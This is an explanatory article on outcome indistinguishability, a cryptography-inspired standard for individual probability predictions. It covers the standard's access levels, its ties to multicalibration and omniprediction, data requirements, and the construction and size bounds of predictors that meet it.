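# Outcome Indistinguishability: Judging Predicted Probabilities by Whether Their Outcomes Can Be Told Apart from Real Ones

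## What does it mean for an individual's predicted probability to be right?

Outcome indistinguishability is a standard for algorithms that assign probabilities to single events, such as a patient surviving five years after a cancer diagnosis or a borrower repaying a loan. An algorithm meets the standard if no observer from a chosen class can tell real outcomes from outcomes simulated by flipping coins weighted by the algorithm's probabilities. The computer scientists Cynthia Dwork, Michael P. Kim, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona introduced it in *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), using an idea from cryptography. The standard addresses an older question, shared with statistics and philosophy, about what a probability means when the event happens only once.

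### One event per person

Suppose a hospital's program gives a patient a 0.7 chance of surviving five years. The patient will survive or die, and neither result shows that 0.7 was the right number. We can toss a coin repeatedly and count how often it lands heads, but we can observe only once whether a particular patient survives five years or a particular loan is repaid, so we have no such count for either.

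The usual fix is to count outcomes among similar people. This works when records contain little detail. If the program is given only the shape of a tumour and the patient's age, patients fall into a small number of types, and 0.7 can mean that 70 percent of patients of this type survive. But a modern record may hold genome-wide risk factors or, for a borrower, years of online transactions. As Dwork and colleagues point out, each person then has a unique record, and counting no longer works because every type has one member and the frequency within it is 0 or 1.

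*Outcome Indistinguishability* starts from a survey by the statistician Philip Dawid, *On Individual Risk* (2014), which found that all the main interpretations of probability fall short to some degree as accounts of one person's risk. One example is Sam, who may or may not die in the next twelve months. An insurer can match Sam with other people on age, sex, smoking and exercise and use the death rate in that group. The answer depends on which variables the insurer picks, a difficulty called the reference-class problem. Adding more variables does not solve it, because the matching group shrinks until only Sam remains. Sometimes two groupings are equally justified. If a student called Karl is about to sit a statistics exam, his failure rate in other subjects gives one risk and the other students' failure rate in statistics gives another.

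Public discussion of risk often presents a group's risk as an individual's. Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent. Dawid traces the figure to the website of a genetics company, which gave risks of "up to 87%" for the group of people with a mutation in either of two genes.

Dawid also tries the opposite approach, starting with individual forecasts and checking them against frequencies. The average forecast must match the actual rate in every subset that one can pick out using the forecaster's own information, such as all Tuesdays that follow two wet days. Two forecasters who work from the same information and both meet this requirement must agree in the limit of an infinite sequence. This gives little help with Sam's individual risk, because one can change the forecasts for any finite number of people without violating the requirement,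 and no general procedure can guarantee forecasts that satisfy it. Later work kept Dawid's practice of judging forecasts against outcomes and never against "true" individual risks, whose existence he denies.

Philosophers have not settled the matter since. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, still treats the meaning of probability as an open question and argues that every probability, even that of a fair die, depends on someone's choice of which facts to consider and how to turn them into a number. The gap is also a practical problem for people who design algorithms. *Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball*, the Simons Foundation's announcement of a public lecture by Dwork, says that without an account of the probability of a non-repeatable event, "we cannot even specify the goal of an ideal algorithm."

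### A test from cryptography

Cryptographers had met a similar difficulty with randomness. They need strings of bits that look random, but it is not obvious what that should mean. Their answer was computational indistinguishability. Shafi Goldwasser's *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* considers algorithms that receive one string and output 0 or 1, and calls two sources of strings indistinguishable if every efficient algorithm outputs 1 with nearly the same probability on both. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the length of the string, and "nearly" means that the gap between the two probabilities shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in that length. Goldwasser and Silvio Micali introduced the notion to define secure encryption. Andrew Yao then used it to define pseudorandomness. A source is pseudorandom if no efficient algorithm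 can tell it from fair coin flips.

Two features of this definition carry over to prediction. First, two sources can be statistically far apart and still indistinguishable if one-way functions (which are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, as most cryptographers assume. Second, the definition has no meaning for a single string, since either source could have produced it. Similarly, a single patient's survival is consistent with a prediction of either 0.7 or 0.2, so one can only compare two ways of producing outcomes across a whole population.

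Dwork and colleagues were well placed to borrow from cryptography. In June 2020 the Simons Foundation, which funds basic research in the United States, set up the Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness, with Reingold as director. *Foundation Announces Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness* lists cryptography first among the fields in which theory played a revolutionary role. In *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness*, also published by the foundation, Reingold likens the study of fairness to cryptography in the 1980s, when many of the basic definitions were still missing. The collaboration's 13 principal investigators shared $2 million a year from January 2021, and four of the paper's five authors, all except Kim, acknowledge it as a funder. Dwork and colleagues posted the paper in November 2020 and presented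 it in June 2021 at STOC, a leading annual conference in theoretical computer science, held online that year.

### The definition

An individual, i, is the record of a person that the algorithm receives. Nature is the unknown process that produces individuals and their real outcomes. The theory models it as a fixed joint distribution D* over pairs (i, o*), where the real outcome o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Nature's predictor, p*, gives the probability that o* = 1 for each individual i. The theory does not require outcomes to involve real chance, so p* may be either 0 or 1 for each individual.

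We never observe the true probabilities p*, because the data contain only outcomes. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) gives this as the reason why prediction, unlike sorting a list of numbers, has no well-defined notion of a correct answer. Without p*, we can't measure how far a predictor is from it.

A predictor p̃ is a function that gives each individual a number between 0 and 1. We can use any predictor to simulate outcomes by drawing an individual i from the same population and flipping a coin that lands on 1 with probability p̃(i). The result is the modelled outcome õ, and the pairs (i, õ) follow a distribution D(p̃). Individuals are drawn the same way as in Nature's distribution, so only the source of the outcome differs.

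A distinguisher A is an algorithm that receives a person with an outcome, real or modelled, and outputs 0 or 1. The predictor p̃ satisfies outcome indistinguishability (OI) for a chosen class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if for every A in the class

| Pr[A(i, o*; p̃) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ; p̃) = 1] | ≤ ε.

The first probability is over pairs from D* and the second over pairs from D(p̃). The p̃ after the semicolon stands for the distinguisher's access to the predictor, which varies between forms of the definition. The left-hand side is the distinguishing advantage of A.

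Suppose smokers over sixty are a tenth of all patients, 60 percent of them survive, and the predictor gives them an average survival probability of 0.4. Let A output 1 for a surviving smoker over sixty and 0 in every other case. It outputs 1 with probability 0.06 on real outcomes and 0.04 on modelled ones. The advantage is 0.02, so the predictor fails at a tolerance of 0.01. Only the size of the difference matters, so outputting 1 more often on modelled outcomes than on real ones counts against the predictor just as much.

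Dwork and colleagues illustrate the definition with an extreme case in which p* is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half, so chance plays no part. Suppose no efficient algorithm can use a person's record to guess which half they belong to much better than a coin flip would. A predictor that assigns 1/2 to everyone is then off by 1/2 for every person, but it still passes against all efficient distinguishers.

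The reason takes a few steps. Suppose some efficient A had advantage δ, outputting 1 more often on real outcomes. Take anyone's record and run A on it twice, once with outcome 1 and once with outcome 0. If A outputs 1 for exactly one of them, guess that outcome; otherwise flip a coin. Under the predictor, the modelled outcome is equally likely to be the person's real outcome or its opposite, so δ is half the difference between A's rate of 1s on right outcomes and its rate on wrong ones. The guess beats a coin flip by exactly that half-difference, and is therefore right with probability 1/2 + δ. Since no efficient algorithm can guess noticeably better than 1/2, δ must be tiny. (If A leans the other way, reverse the guesses.)

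Whether the predictions pass depends on the class of distinguishers. A distinguisher with a list of who is in each half could output 1 whenever the outcome matches the list. It would always output 1 on real outcomes but only half the time on modelled ones, an advantage of 1/2.

Ordinary error scores don't reveal the difference either. Gopalan and Hu recall that a predictor's average squared error is the sum of its squared distance from p* and the randomness in the outcomes, and that the size of each part can't be determined from the data. Predicting 1/2 for everyone in the hidden-halves population gives an average squared error of 1/4, all of which comes from the distance from p*. The error would also be 1/4 if Nature flipped a fair coin for each person, but then all of it would come from randomness in the outcomes.

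### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that estimates people's chances of surviving five years. The board receives patient files with either the real outcomes or outcomes generated from the program's probabilities. The program passes if the board cannot tell which it received.

At the first level, no-access OI, the board sees only a patient's file and an outcome, not the program's prediction. At the second, sample-access OI, it also sees the prediction p̃(i) for that patient. A second-level board can do anything a first-level board can, because it can ignore the prediction. These two levels are closely related to multiaccuracy and multicalibration, two conditions from fairness research that require predictions to be right on average within many groups at once.

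Oracle-access OI is the third level. The board can now get the program's prediction for any patient, real or invented, such as people who resemble the patient in the file. One query about the patient in the file returns p̃(i), so the board can still do everything it could at the second level.

At the fourth level, code-access OI, the board reads the predictor's program and can run it instead of making queries. Larger programs take longer to run, so a distinguisher of fixed size might be unable to evaluate a large predictor even once. The definition at this level therefore has to let distinguishers grow with the length of the predictor's description.

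Because distinguishers at each level can simulate those at the level before, a predictor that passes at a higher level also passes at the lower ones, provided the class of distinguishers includes these simulations. Passing also gets harder at higher levels, and much harder at the top two.

In comments on *Outcome Indistinguishability*, the complexity theorist Oded Goldreich describes the basic definition as the ordinary cryptographic notion of computational indistinguishability, restricted to pairs of distributions that share their first element. The later levels extend the ordinary notion by giving the distinguisher access to the predictor, and therefore information about one of the two sources it is trying to tell apart.

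At the third level, the board can query the program freely as well as see the prediction for each file. This gives it added power because it can choose its queries after seeing the file. Dwork and colleagues show this with a variant that they name after the "lunchtime attack" of cryptography. The board may query the program as much as it likes beforehand, but then loses access and keeps only a note of t bits. The test file and its prediction arrive afterward. For each of the 2^t possible notes, one can build a second-level distinguisher with that note already written into it. A predictor that passes against all of these distinguishers also passes against the lunchtime board.

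A real board would look at many files together, but the definition covers only one at a time. If the board has query access and a supply of real cases to practise on, a guarantee for single files extends to batches, with a looser tolerance. Suppose we start with m files that all carry real outcomes and replace those outcomes with modelled ones, one file at a time. If the board can tell the first batch from the last with advantage ε, the m steps between them must add up to at least ε, so the average step contributes at least ε/m. A single-file distinguisher can get this average advantage by putting its file in a random position in such a batch. A predictor with tolerance ε/m against single files therefore has tolerance ε against batches of m. To limit a board with 1,000 files to an advantage of 0.05, this argument requires a single-file tolerance of 0.00005.

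## How does it relate to multicalibration?

No-access OI is nearly equivalent to multiaccuracy, and sample-access OI is nearly equivalent to multicalibration. Researchers designed multiaccuracy and multicalibration to protect groups of people from predictors that work well only on average.

### Accuracy within groups

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 60 percent of the days for which the forecast was 60 percent. More generally, a predictor is calibrated if, for every value v it uses, a fraction v of the people who receive the prediction v have outcome 1.

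Calibration averages over everyone with the same prediction, so it can hide errors about some of them. Gopalan and Hu give the example of a disease-risk predictor that is calibrated for patients in general but not for those with a certain medical history, who are too few to affect the overall figures much. Such errors raise a question of fairness if the small group is a protected minority. Rothblum, in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*, cites evidence that standard machine-learning tools applied to standard data sets can perform quite poorly on protected groups.

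Úrsula Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum responded in 2018 with conditions that apply to a whole collection C of groups at once. The groups can be numerous and can overlap. A simple rule defines each one, for example a small decision tree that reads a person's record and decides whether the person belongs. A predictor is multiaccurate for C, with error α, if every group S in C satisfies

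| E[p*(i) | i in S] − E[p̃(i) | i in S] | ≤ α,

where E stands for the average. We cannot observe p*, but its average over a group is the rate of outcome 1 in that group, which we can estimate from data.

Multiaccuracy still allows a predictor to give similar people very different probabilities. Dwork and colleagues consider a population in which everyone's true probability is 1/2, and a predictor that assigns each person 0 or 1 at random. Its predictions average about 1/2 in every large group that is simple enough, so it is multiaccurate for those groups. Yet it predicts that the event is certain for about half the people and impossible for the rest.

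Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration inside every group. A slice of a group S is the set of its members who receive the same prediction v. In each slice, the rate of outcome 1 must be within α of v. Because a small training set contains too little information about small slices, the definition skips those that hold less than a fraction α/m of their group, where m is the number of different values the predictor can give. Together, a group's skipped slices hold less than a fraction α of its members.

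### From groups to distinguishers and back

The link between multiaccuracy and no-access OI has a short proof. For a group S, let A_S be the distinguisher that answers 1 when the person is in S and the outcome is 1. Its advantage is

| Pr[i in S and o* = 1] − Pr[i in S and õ = 1] | = Pr[i in S] × | E[p*(i) | i in S] − E[p̃(i) | i in S] |.

The advantage is the multiaccuracy error on S times the share of people in S. In the earlier example, smokers over sixty were a tenth of all patients and the predictor's average prediction for them was off by 0.2, so the advantage was 0.02. If γ is the share of people in the smallest group in C, then a tolerance of αγ against all the distinguishers A_S guarantees multiaccuracy with error α.

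For the converse, let A be any deterministic distinguisher. Let S₁ be the people for whom A outputs 1 when the outcome is 1, and S₀ those for whom it outputs 1 when the outcome is 0. A's advantage is at most the multiaccuracy error on S₁ plus the error on S₀, each multiplied by the group's share of the population. Since a share is at most 1, multiaccuracy with error ε/2 on all such groups gives no-access OI with tolerance ε. The bound can be loose. If A outputs 1 for exactly the smokers, whatever the outcome, then S₁ and S₀ are the same group and A's advantage is zero, however wrong the predictions for smokers are.

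Deciding whether someone belongs to S takes about as much computation as running A_S, so both translations preserve complexity. Accuracy for every group that an efficient algorithm can identify is therefore essentially the same goal as OI against every efficient board that cannot see the predictions.

Group size matters when we go from OI to multiaccuracy because multiaccuracy concerns the average error among members of S, while a distinguisher's advantage is a difference in probability over the whole population. If S holds 1 percent of people and the predictions for them are off by 0.5 on average, A_S has an advantage of only 0.005. To rule out average errors above 0.1 in this group, we need an OI tolerance of 0.001.

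### When the board also sees the predictions

Suppose S is half the population. Half the people in S have a true risk of 0.2 and the other half 0.6, and the predictor swaps the two numbers. The true and predicted risks both average 0.4 over S, so A_S outputs 1 with probability 0.2 on both real and modelled outcomes and has no advantage.

Now suppose a distinguisher also reads the prediction, and outputs 1 only if the person is in S, the outcome is 1 and the prediction is 0.6. Members of S with this prediction make up a quarter of the population, and their true risk is 0.2. The distinguisher outputs 1 with probability 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 on real outcomes and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 on modelled ones, so its advantage is 0.10.

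A board without the predictions could also catch the swap if C happened to include the low-risk half of S as a group. Multicalibration doesn't need C to include that group, because it uses the predictor's own values to divide S into slices. For a fixed predictor, multicalibration is multiaccuracy on all these slices, and Dwork and colleagues use this equivalence to extend their proof to sample-access OI.

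Outcome Indistinguishability first rounds each prediction to the middle of one of m equal bins, which moves it by at most 1/(2m), and treats the rounded numbers as the predictions. For each group S and bin value u, it uses a distinguisher that outputs 1 if the person is in S, the outcome is 1 and the prediction is u. The distinguisher's advantage is the calibration error in the slice of S with prediction u, times that slice's share of the population. Multicalibration only counts slices that hold at least α/m of their group, and each group holds at least γ of the population, so the share is at least αγ/m. A tolerance of α²γ/m therefore guarantees multicalibration with error α. With ten bins, a smallest group of 2 percent and α = 0.1, this tolerance is 0.00002, compared with 0.002 for multiaccuracy.

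In the other direction, each distinguisher yields 2m groups, one for each combination of outcome and bin. Multicalibration with error ε/4 on these groups gives sample-access OI with tolerance ε. For each outcome, the slices large enough to count add at most ε/4 to the advantage, and those too small to count add at most ε/4 more, because there are at most m of them and each holds less than ε/(4m) of its group.

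Dwork and colleagues reject allowing larger errors in smaller slices because the resulting condition is too weak, even though it would avoid the dependence on group size and make the algorithms easier to work with. A predictor could pass regardless of the true risks by giving each person one of 1/α values at random. Each slice would then hold at most about a fraction α of the population, so the permitted error would be about 1.

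Calibration without groups is also a form of OI. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs (prediction, real outcome) and (prediction, modelled outcome) have the same distribution. The distinguishers take the prediction and the outcome as input, but not the person's record. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error, is the average gap between a prediction and the rate of outcome 1 among the people who receive it. This error equals the largest advantage any such distinguisher can have.

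This measure is unstable because it allows distinguishers whose answers change abruptly with tiny changes in the prediction. Suppose half the population always has outcome 0, the other half always has outcome 1, and everyone gets the prediction 1/2. The predictor is perfectly calibrated. If we change the predictions to 0.499 for people with outcome 0 and 0.501 for the rest, the expected calibration error jumps from 0 to 0.499, since a distinguisher can now separate the halves by checking whether the prediction is above 1/2. Rounding the predictions into bins does not reliably fix this, because the error then depends on the number of bins. With an odd number, both predictions land in the middle bin and the error is 0, but with a large even number, they land in different bins and the error is close to 1/2. Smooth calibration error is more stable because it allows only distinguishers whose answers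 change gradually with the prediction.

### What a decision-maker gains

Gopalan and Hu use the example of deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying one on a dry day gives a loss of 0.1, and being without one in the rain gives a loss of 0.9. Someone who knows the true chance of rain should carry an umbrella whenever it is at least 0.1. If the forecasts are calibrated, someone who knows only the forecast does best by applying the same rule to it, and every other decision can likewise be made as if the forecast were the true chance. But calibrated forecasts can be uninformative, since a forecaster who predicts the yearly average every day is perfectly calibrated.

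Omniprediction is a stronger guarantee that compares the predictor with a benchmark class of decision rules, each of which reads a person's record and chooses an action. Let ℓ(o, t) be the loss from action t when the outcome is o, and let k(p) be the action with the lowest expected loss if the probability of outcome 1 is p. A predictor is an omnipredictor for a family of losses if, for every loss in the family and every benchmark rule c,

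E[ℓ(o*, k(p̃(i)))] ≤ E[ℓ(o*, c(i))] + ε.

A hospital could then train one predictor for several departments that weigh errors differently. Each department would do nearly as well by acting on the predictions as it would with the best benchmark rule for its own weighting of errors. Gopalan, Adam Kalai, Reingold, Vatsal Sharan and Udi Wieder introduced omniprediction in 2022 and proved that multicalibration is enough for it when the losses are convex and change at a bounded rate.

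Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found that proof too indirect to explain why indistinguishability should help with decisions, and gave a more direct argument. For each loss and each rule c, they define a distinguisher

u(i, o) = ℓ(o, c(i)) − ℓ(o, k(p̃(i))),

which is the extra loss from following c instead of the predictor. Its output can be any number, so its advantage is the gap between its average on real outcomes and its average on modelled ones. A predictor satisfies loss OI if this gap is at most ε for every loss and every rule.

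On modelled outcomes, p̃(i) is the true probability by construction, so the action k(p̃(i)) is the best one for each person and the average of u cannot be negative. Replacing modelled outcomes with real ones changes this average by at most ε, so on real outcomes it is at least −ε. So no benchmark rule can beat the predictor by more than ε, as omniprediction requires.

Gopalan and colleagues also split loss OI into two simpler conditions. Decision OI requires the loss from acting on the predictions to be nearly the same on real and modelled outcomes. Calibration is enough to guarantee this, because the distinguishers use only the prediction and the outcome. Hypothesis OI requires the same of each benchmark rule's loss. Its distinguishers use the record and the outcome but not the prediction, and it reduces to multiaccuracy.

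To see why, let Δ(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t), the extra loss from action t when the outcome is 1 rather than 0. The difference between c's expected loss on modelled and real outcomes is the average of Δ(c(i)) × (p̃(i) − o*). Hypothesis OI requires this average to be close to zero. This condition is multiaccuracy with the weight Δ(c(i)) in place of group membership. A predictor with decision OI error ε₁ and hypothesis OI error ε₂ has loss OI error at most ε₁ + ε₂.

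So a predictor needs only calibration over the whole population and multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues call this combination calibrated multiaccuracy, and it is weaker than multicalibration. For the losses used in linear and logistic regression, Δ(t) is −t, and multiaccuracy for the benchmark class itself is enough. The best algorithms they compare reach calibrated multiaccuracy with about as many calls to a learning subroutine as multiaccuracy alone requires, and far fewer than multicalibration requires.

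Multicalibration does not always imply loss OI. Gopalan and colleagues construct a perfectly multicalibrated predictor that fails loss OI for a fourth-power loss at every tolerance below 4/9. This is consistent with the equivalence between multicalibration and sample-access OI, which pairs each class of distinguishers with its own collection of groups. The distinguishers for a particular loss may correspond to groups outside the collection on which the predictor is multicalibrated.

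A predictor with low average loss can have high loss in some groups. Rothblum describes work with Yona that uses OI to learn a single predictor for many overlapping groups. The predictor's loss in each group is not much larger than that of the best benchmark predictor for that group. The loss function can include fairness concerns.

### Which conditions are necessary?

Multiaccuracy without calibration can be useless for decisions. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each record is a series of fair coin flips, the outcome is the last flip, and the distinguishers use only the number of heads. A predictor that copies the first flip passes against all of them, because swapping the first and last flips doesn't change the number of heads. But the first flip contains no information about the last, so the predictor does no better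 than guessing. A rule that follows the majority of the flips would do slightly better. However, the paper proves that one can match the best benchmark rule to within ε by running an algorithm that produces multiaccurate predictors on the order of 1/ε⁵ times, changing the outcomes in its training data between runs.

*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) proves that omniprediction requires none of these fairness conditions. In its example, records are strings of two or more random bits, the outcome is 1 if the number of ones is odd, and each benchmark rule looks at a single bit. Predicting 1/2 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated for these rules, so it gives an omnipredictor for convex losses of bounded steepness. Raising the prediction to 1 for everyone with outcome 1, and leaving it at 1/2 for the rest, gives another omnipredictor, because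 moving a prediction towards the true probability never increases the expected loss. But the average prediction is now 3/4, while only half the population has outcome 1, so a distinguisher that repeats the outcome has an advantage of 1/4.

Loss OI requires a form of calibrated multiaccuracy under mild conditions. The loss function must have a neutral action, which gives the same loss whatever the outcome, such as guessing 1/2 under squared error. The benchmark class must also include every rule that always takes the same action.

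The proof compares the predictor with the rule that always takes the neutral action. This rule's loss is the same on real and modelled outcomes, so any gap in u comes from the loss from acting on the predictions. Loss OI with error α therefore gives decision OI with error α. Combining this with the comparison for any other rule gives hypothesis OI with error 2α. Casacuberta and colleagues conclude that omnipredictors are more plentiful than predictors with loss OI, and that the many algorithms that rely on loss OI might be less efficient than they could be.

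### How much data is needed?

For a moderate number of groups, multicalibration with an expected calibration error of at most ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better. Earlier algorithms reached this rate only with randomised predictions, and the best algorithms with deterministic predictions needed about 1/ε⁶ samples. At ε = 0.1, the two rates are a thousand and a million samples, ignoring constants. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an algorithm that produces a deterministic predictor from about 1/ε³ samples.

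Randomised predictions are awkward for a fairness guarantee because two people with identical records can receive different numbers. They also make audits harder to reproduce. Making the random choices once and reusing the results avoids both problems, but it can destroy calibration when a few records are very common.

Suppose there are only two records, equally common, one always with outcome 0 and the other always with outcome 1. A predictor randomly assigns each record a prediction of 1/3 or 2/3. The first record gets 1/3 with probability 2/3, and the second gets 2/3 with probability 2/3. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, because on average a third of the records predicted 1/3 have outcome 1, as do two-thirds of those predicted 2/3. If we instead fix one of these two predictions for each record, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth avoid this problem by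 first estimating the outcome rate for each record that appears repeatedly in the data. The more often a record appears, the closer its randomised predictions must stay to the estimate, so fixing one prediction per record adds little calibration error.

The same method works for any finite class of sample-access distinguishers. The number of samples it needs is proportional to 1/ε² times the logarithm of the size of the class, again ignoring smaller factors. This explains why multicalibration needs more samples. Expected calibration error adds up the errors at about 1/ε different predicted values, and detecting the total requires a distinguisher with the right direction, too high or too low, at each value. There are about 2 to the power 1/ε combinations of directions, and the logarithm of that number supplies the extra factor of 1/ε. Omniprediction needs far fewer distinguishers because it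 only requires checking calibration above and below thresholds, along with multiaccuracy for the functions Δ(c(i)). If a finite class can represent those functions closely enough, the number of samples grows only as 1/ε² times the logarithm of the size of that class.

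## How is such a predictor built, and what does each level cost?

Dwork and colleagues use the same procedure to build predictors for all four levels of access. It starts from a crude guess and corrects the predictions whenever a distinguisher succeeds. The number of corrections is modest at every level. The resulting program is also modest in size at the two lower levels, where the distinguisher gets either no prediction or only the one for the sampled person, but it can become enormous once distinguishers can query the program or read its code.

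### Correcting the predictions

The procedure begins by predicting 1/2 for everyone. In each round it looks for a distinguisher A whose advantage against the current predictor p is above ε. If there is none, p meets the standard and the procedure stops. Otherwise, let Δ be A's signed advantage, which is the probability that A outputs 1 on real outcomes minus the probability that it does so on modelled ones. For each person i, the procedure computes

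δ(i) = A(i, 1; p) − A(i, 0; p).

This is 1 if A outputs 1 only when the person's outcome is 1, −1 if A outputs 1 only when the outcome is 0, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference to A. The new prediction is

p(i) + (Δ/2) × δ(i).

If the result is below 0 or above 1, the procedure replaces it with 0 or 1.

The procedure can start from any predictor, so we can apply one round to the earlier example of swapped risks in group S. The distinguisher that detects the swap outputs 1 for members of S with outcome 1 and prediction 0.6, and its signed advantage is −0.10. Here δ is 1 for members of S with prediction 0.6 and 0 for everyone else, so the update lowers the 0.6 predictions in S to 0.55 and changes no other predictions. These people have a true risk of 0.2, so their squared error falls from 0.16 to 0.1225. Because they are a quarter of the population, the average squared error falls by about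 0.0094.

Every round reduces the average squared distance to p*, even though the procedure never sees p*. The reason is that the signed advantage contains information about p*. Changing a person's probability of outcome 1 from p(i) to p*(i) changes the probability that A outputs 1 by (p*(i) − p(i)) × δ(i), so

Δ = E[(p*(i) − p(i)) × δ(i)].

If we expand the square, we find that the update reduces the average squared distance by at least

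Δ × E[(p*(i) − p(i)) × δ(i)] − (Δ²/4) × E[δ(i)²].

The first term is Δ², and the second is at most Δ²/4 because δ(i)² is never more than 1. The distance therefore falls by at least 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. Moving predictions back into the range from 0 to 1 never increases the distance, because p* is also in that range. In the example, the guaranteed fall is 0.0075, but the actual fall is larger because δ is 0 for three-quarters of the population, which makes the second term smaller.

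The initial prediction of 1/2 is always within 1/2 of the true probability, so the average squared distance starts at 1/4 or less. The procedure therefore stops after at most 1/(3ε²) rounds, which is 33 rounds for ε = 0.1 and 3,333 for ε = 0.01. This limit does not depend on the number of distinguishers or on how complicated p* is.

The procedure can stop long before the predictions reach p*. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the class has only one distinguisher, which outputs 1 for members of S whose outcome is 1 and whose prediction is above 0.3. In the swapped-risk example, each round removes an eighth of the remaining error for the people whose prediction started at 0.6. After six rounds, their prediction is about 0.38, while their true risk is 0.2. The procedure stops there because the distinguisher's advantage is below 0.05.

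At the upper levels, the distinguishers need access to the predictor while it is still being built. Dwork and colleagues therefore give them the current predictor in each round. That predictor is fixed within the round, so A's answers are fixed too and the proof works as before.

Each round includes a search for a successful distinguisher, so the procedure can be slow even if it takes few rounds. Trying every distinguisher takes time proportional to the size of the class, which is far too long for a class such as "all circuits with a thousand gates". Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that for multiaccuracy and multicalibration, this search can be as hard as agnostic learning, the task of finding the best-fitting rule in a class when no rule fits the data perfectly. Agnostic learning is known to be hard for many classes. They also showed that if agnostic learning is feasible for a class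 of groups, so is multicalibration. The size bounds that follow therefore show that a predictor of a certain size exists, but not that it can be found in a reasonable time.

### How large the program becomes

Suppose each distinguisher is a circuit with at most s logic gates. In each round, the procedure builds the new predictor by adding gates to the old one.

At the two lower levels, each round adds two copies of A, one for each possible outcome, and a few gates for the arithmetic. If A needs the current prediction for the person, it can take it from the existing circuit, which has already computed it. Each round adds at most 3s gates, so the final size is O(s/ε²), meaning at most a constant times s/ε². For ε = 0.1, that is on the order of 100 × s gates. *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2025) cites a 2018 proof that any construction that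 treats the distinguishers as black boxes must call them on the order of 1/ε² times, so no procedure of this kind could make far fewer calls.

With query access, A can query the predictions for q other people, which the old circuit has not computed, so the new circuit needs a full copy of the old one for every query. The new circuit contains two copies of A, each making q queries, and needs one more copy of the old circuit for the person's own prediction, which makes 2q + 1 copies in total. The size multiplies by roughly this factor in every round, and the final bound is s × q^O(1/ε²). With ten queries and ε = 0.1, 33 rounds multiply the size by 21^33, which is more than 10^43. Letting each version of the program call the previous one would keep its text short, but the bound on its running time would grow in the same way.

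With code access, the bound on the predictor's size depends on how fast the distinguishers can grow with n, the length of the predictor's description. If their size grows only like the square root of n, the predictor needs at most about s/ε⁴ gates. If it grows slightly faster than n, which is enough to run the predictor a few times, the bound is similar to the one for query access. If it can grow like n^k for some fixed k above 1, each round can raise the predictor's size to a power of about 2k. These exponents multiply across rounds, so the final bound is s^(2^O(1/ε²)), which is doubly exponential in 1/ε². For k = 2 and ε = 0.1, 33 rounds allow an exponent of 4^33, or about 7 × 10^19.

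Even this bound does not depend on the complexity of p*. Dwork and Tankala restate the result without reference to code, in terms of supersimulators, which are predictors that pass against distinguishers polynomially larger than themselves. For any way of assigning outcomes to n-bit records, there is a predictor of some polynomial size s that passes with tolerance 1/10 against every distinguisher of size up to s^100.

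This is consistent with earlier proofs that a predictor must be larger than the distinguishers it passes against, because those proofs fix the predictor's size first and then choose a Nature to defeat it. For example, they choose outcomes that no circuit of that size can approximate but a somewhat larger circuit can compute exactly, and the larger circuit then serves as the distinguisher. Dwork and Tankala let the predictor's size depend on Nature. This helps because the correction procedure produces a series of ever larger predictors and tests each against distinguishers larger than itself. At most O(1/ε²) of these tests can end in a correction, so one of the predictors must pass.

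Dwork and Tankala also give a new proof, using a technique from graph theory, but their bound on the predictor's size for code access is still doubly exponential in 1/ε². For the example with tolerance 1/10, the bound is about n^(10^300).

### Why query access is expensive

Dwork and colleagues show that if counting cliques is hard, then with query access any procedure will need a lot of computation in some cases, even one that avoids all this copying. A clique is a set of points in a network that are all joined to each other, and a k-clique has k points.

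In the construction, each individual is a network with n points, and the population is split into m equal groups. The outcomes in each group encode the number of cliques of one size, and this size increases by one from each group to the next. An outcome is only one bit, so each individual's record also includes a random string that selects some binary digits of the count. The outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. Anyone who can compute this bit for most random strings can recover the whole count.

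Each group has its own distinguisher, which outputs 1 if the individual belongs to that group and the outcome is correct. Counting large cliques directly would take too long, so the distinguisher queries the predictor about smaller ones. Let the neighbourhood of a point be the network formed by the points joined to it. Every j-clique that contains the point corresponds to a (j − 1)-clique in its neighbourhood. If we add up these smaller cliques over all points, we count each j-clique j times:

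j × (number of j-cliques) = sum over all points of (number of (j − 1)-cliques in the neighbourhood).

In a network of four points that are all joined to each other, each neighbourhood is a triangle with 3 edges, so the edge counts add up to 4 × 3 = 12. The network has 4 triangles, and three times that number is also 12. With this identity, a distinguisher needs only n smaller counts, and its running time is about n³ for any clique size.

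The queries are useful only if the predictor is right about the smaller cliques. The proof shows this one group at a time, with a tolerance of 1/(100m). The first distinguisher counts the cliques directly and outputs 1 for every real outcome in its group, so a predictor that passes must produce correct modelled outcomes for at least 99 percent of the group. If rounding a prediction to 0 or 1 gives the wrong bit, the modelled outcome is wrong at least half the time, so rounding must give the right bit for at least 98 percent of the group.

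The second distinguisher can now use the predictor to look up counts for the first group. It might query the few networks for which the predictor is wrong, but a method that Oded Goldreich and Rothblum published in 2018 solves this problem. The method computes the count for any network from the counts for a small number of random ones, even if the counts are wrong for a bit less than a quarter of the random networks. With reliable counts for the first group, the second distinguisher can check outcomes in the second group, so a predictor that passes must be mostly right there too. The same argument applies to each later group.

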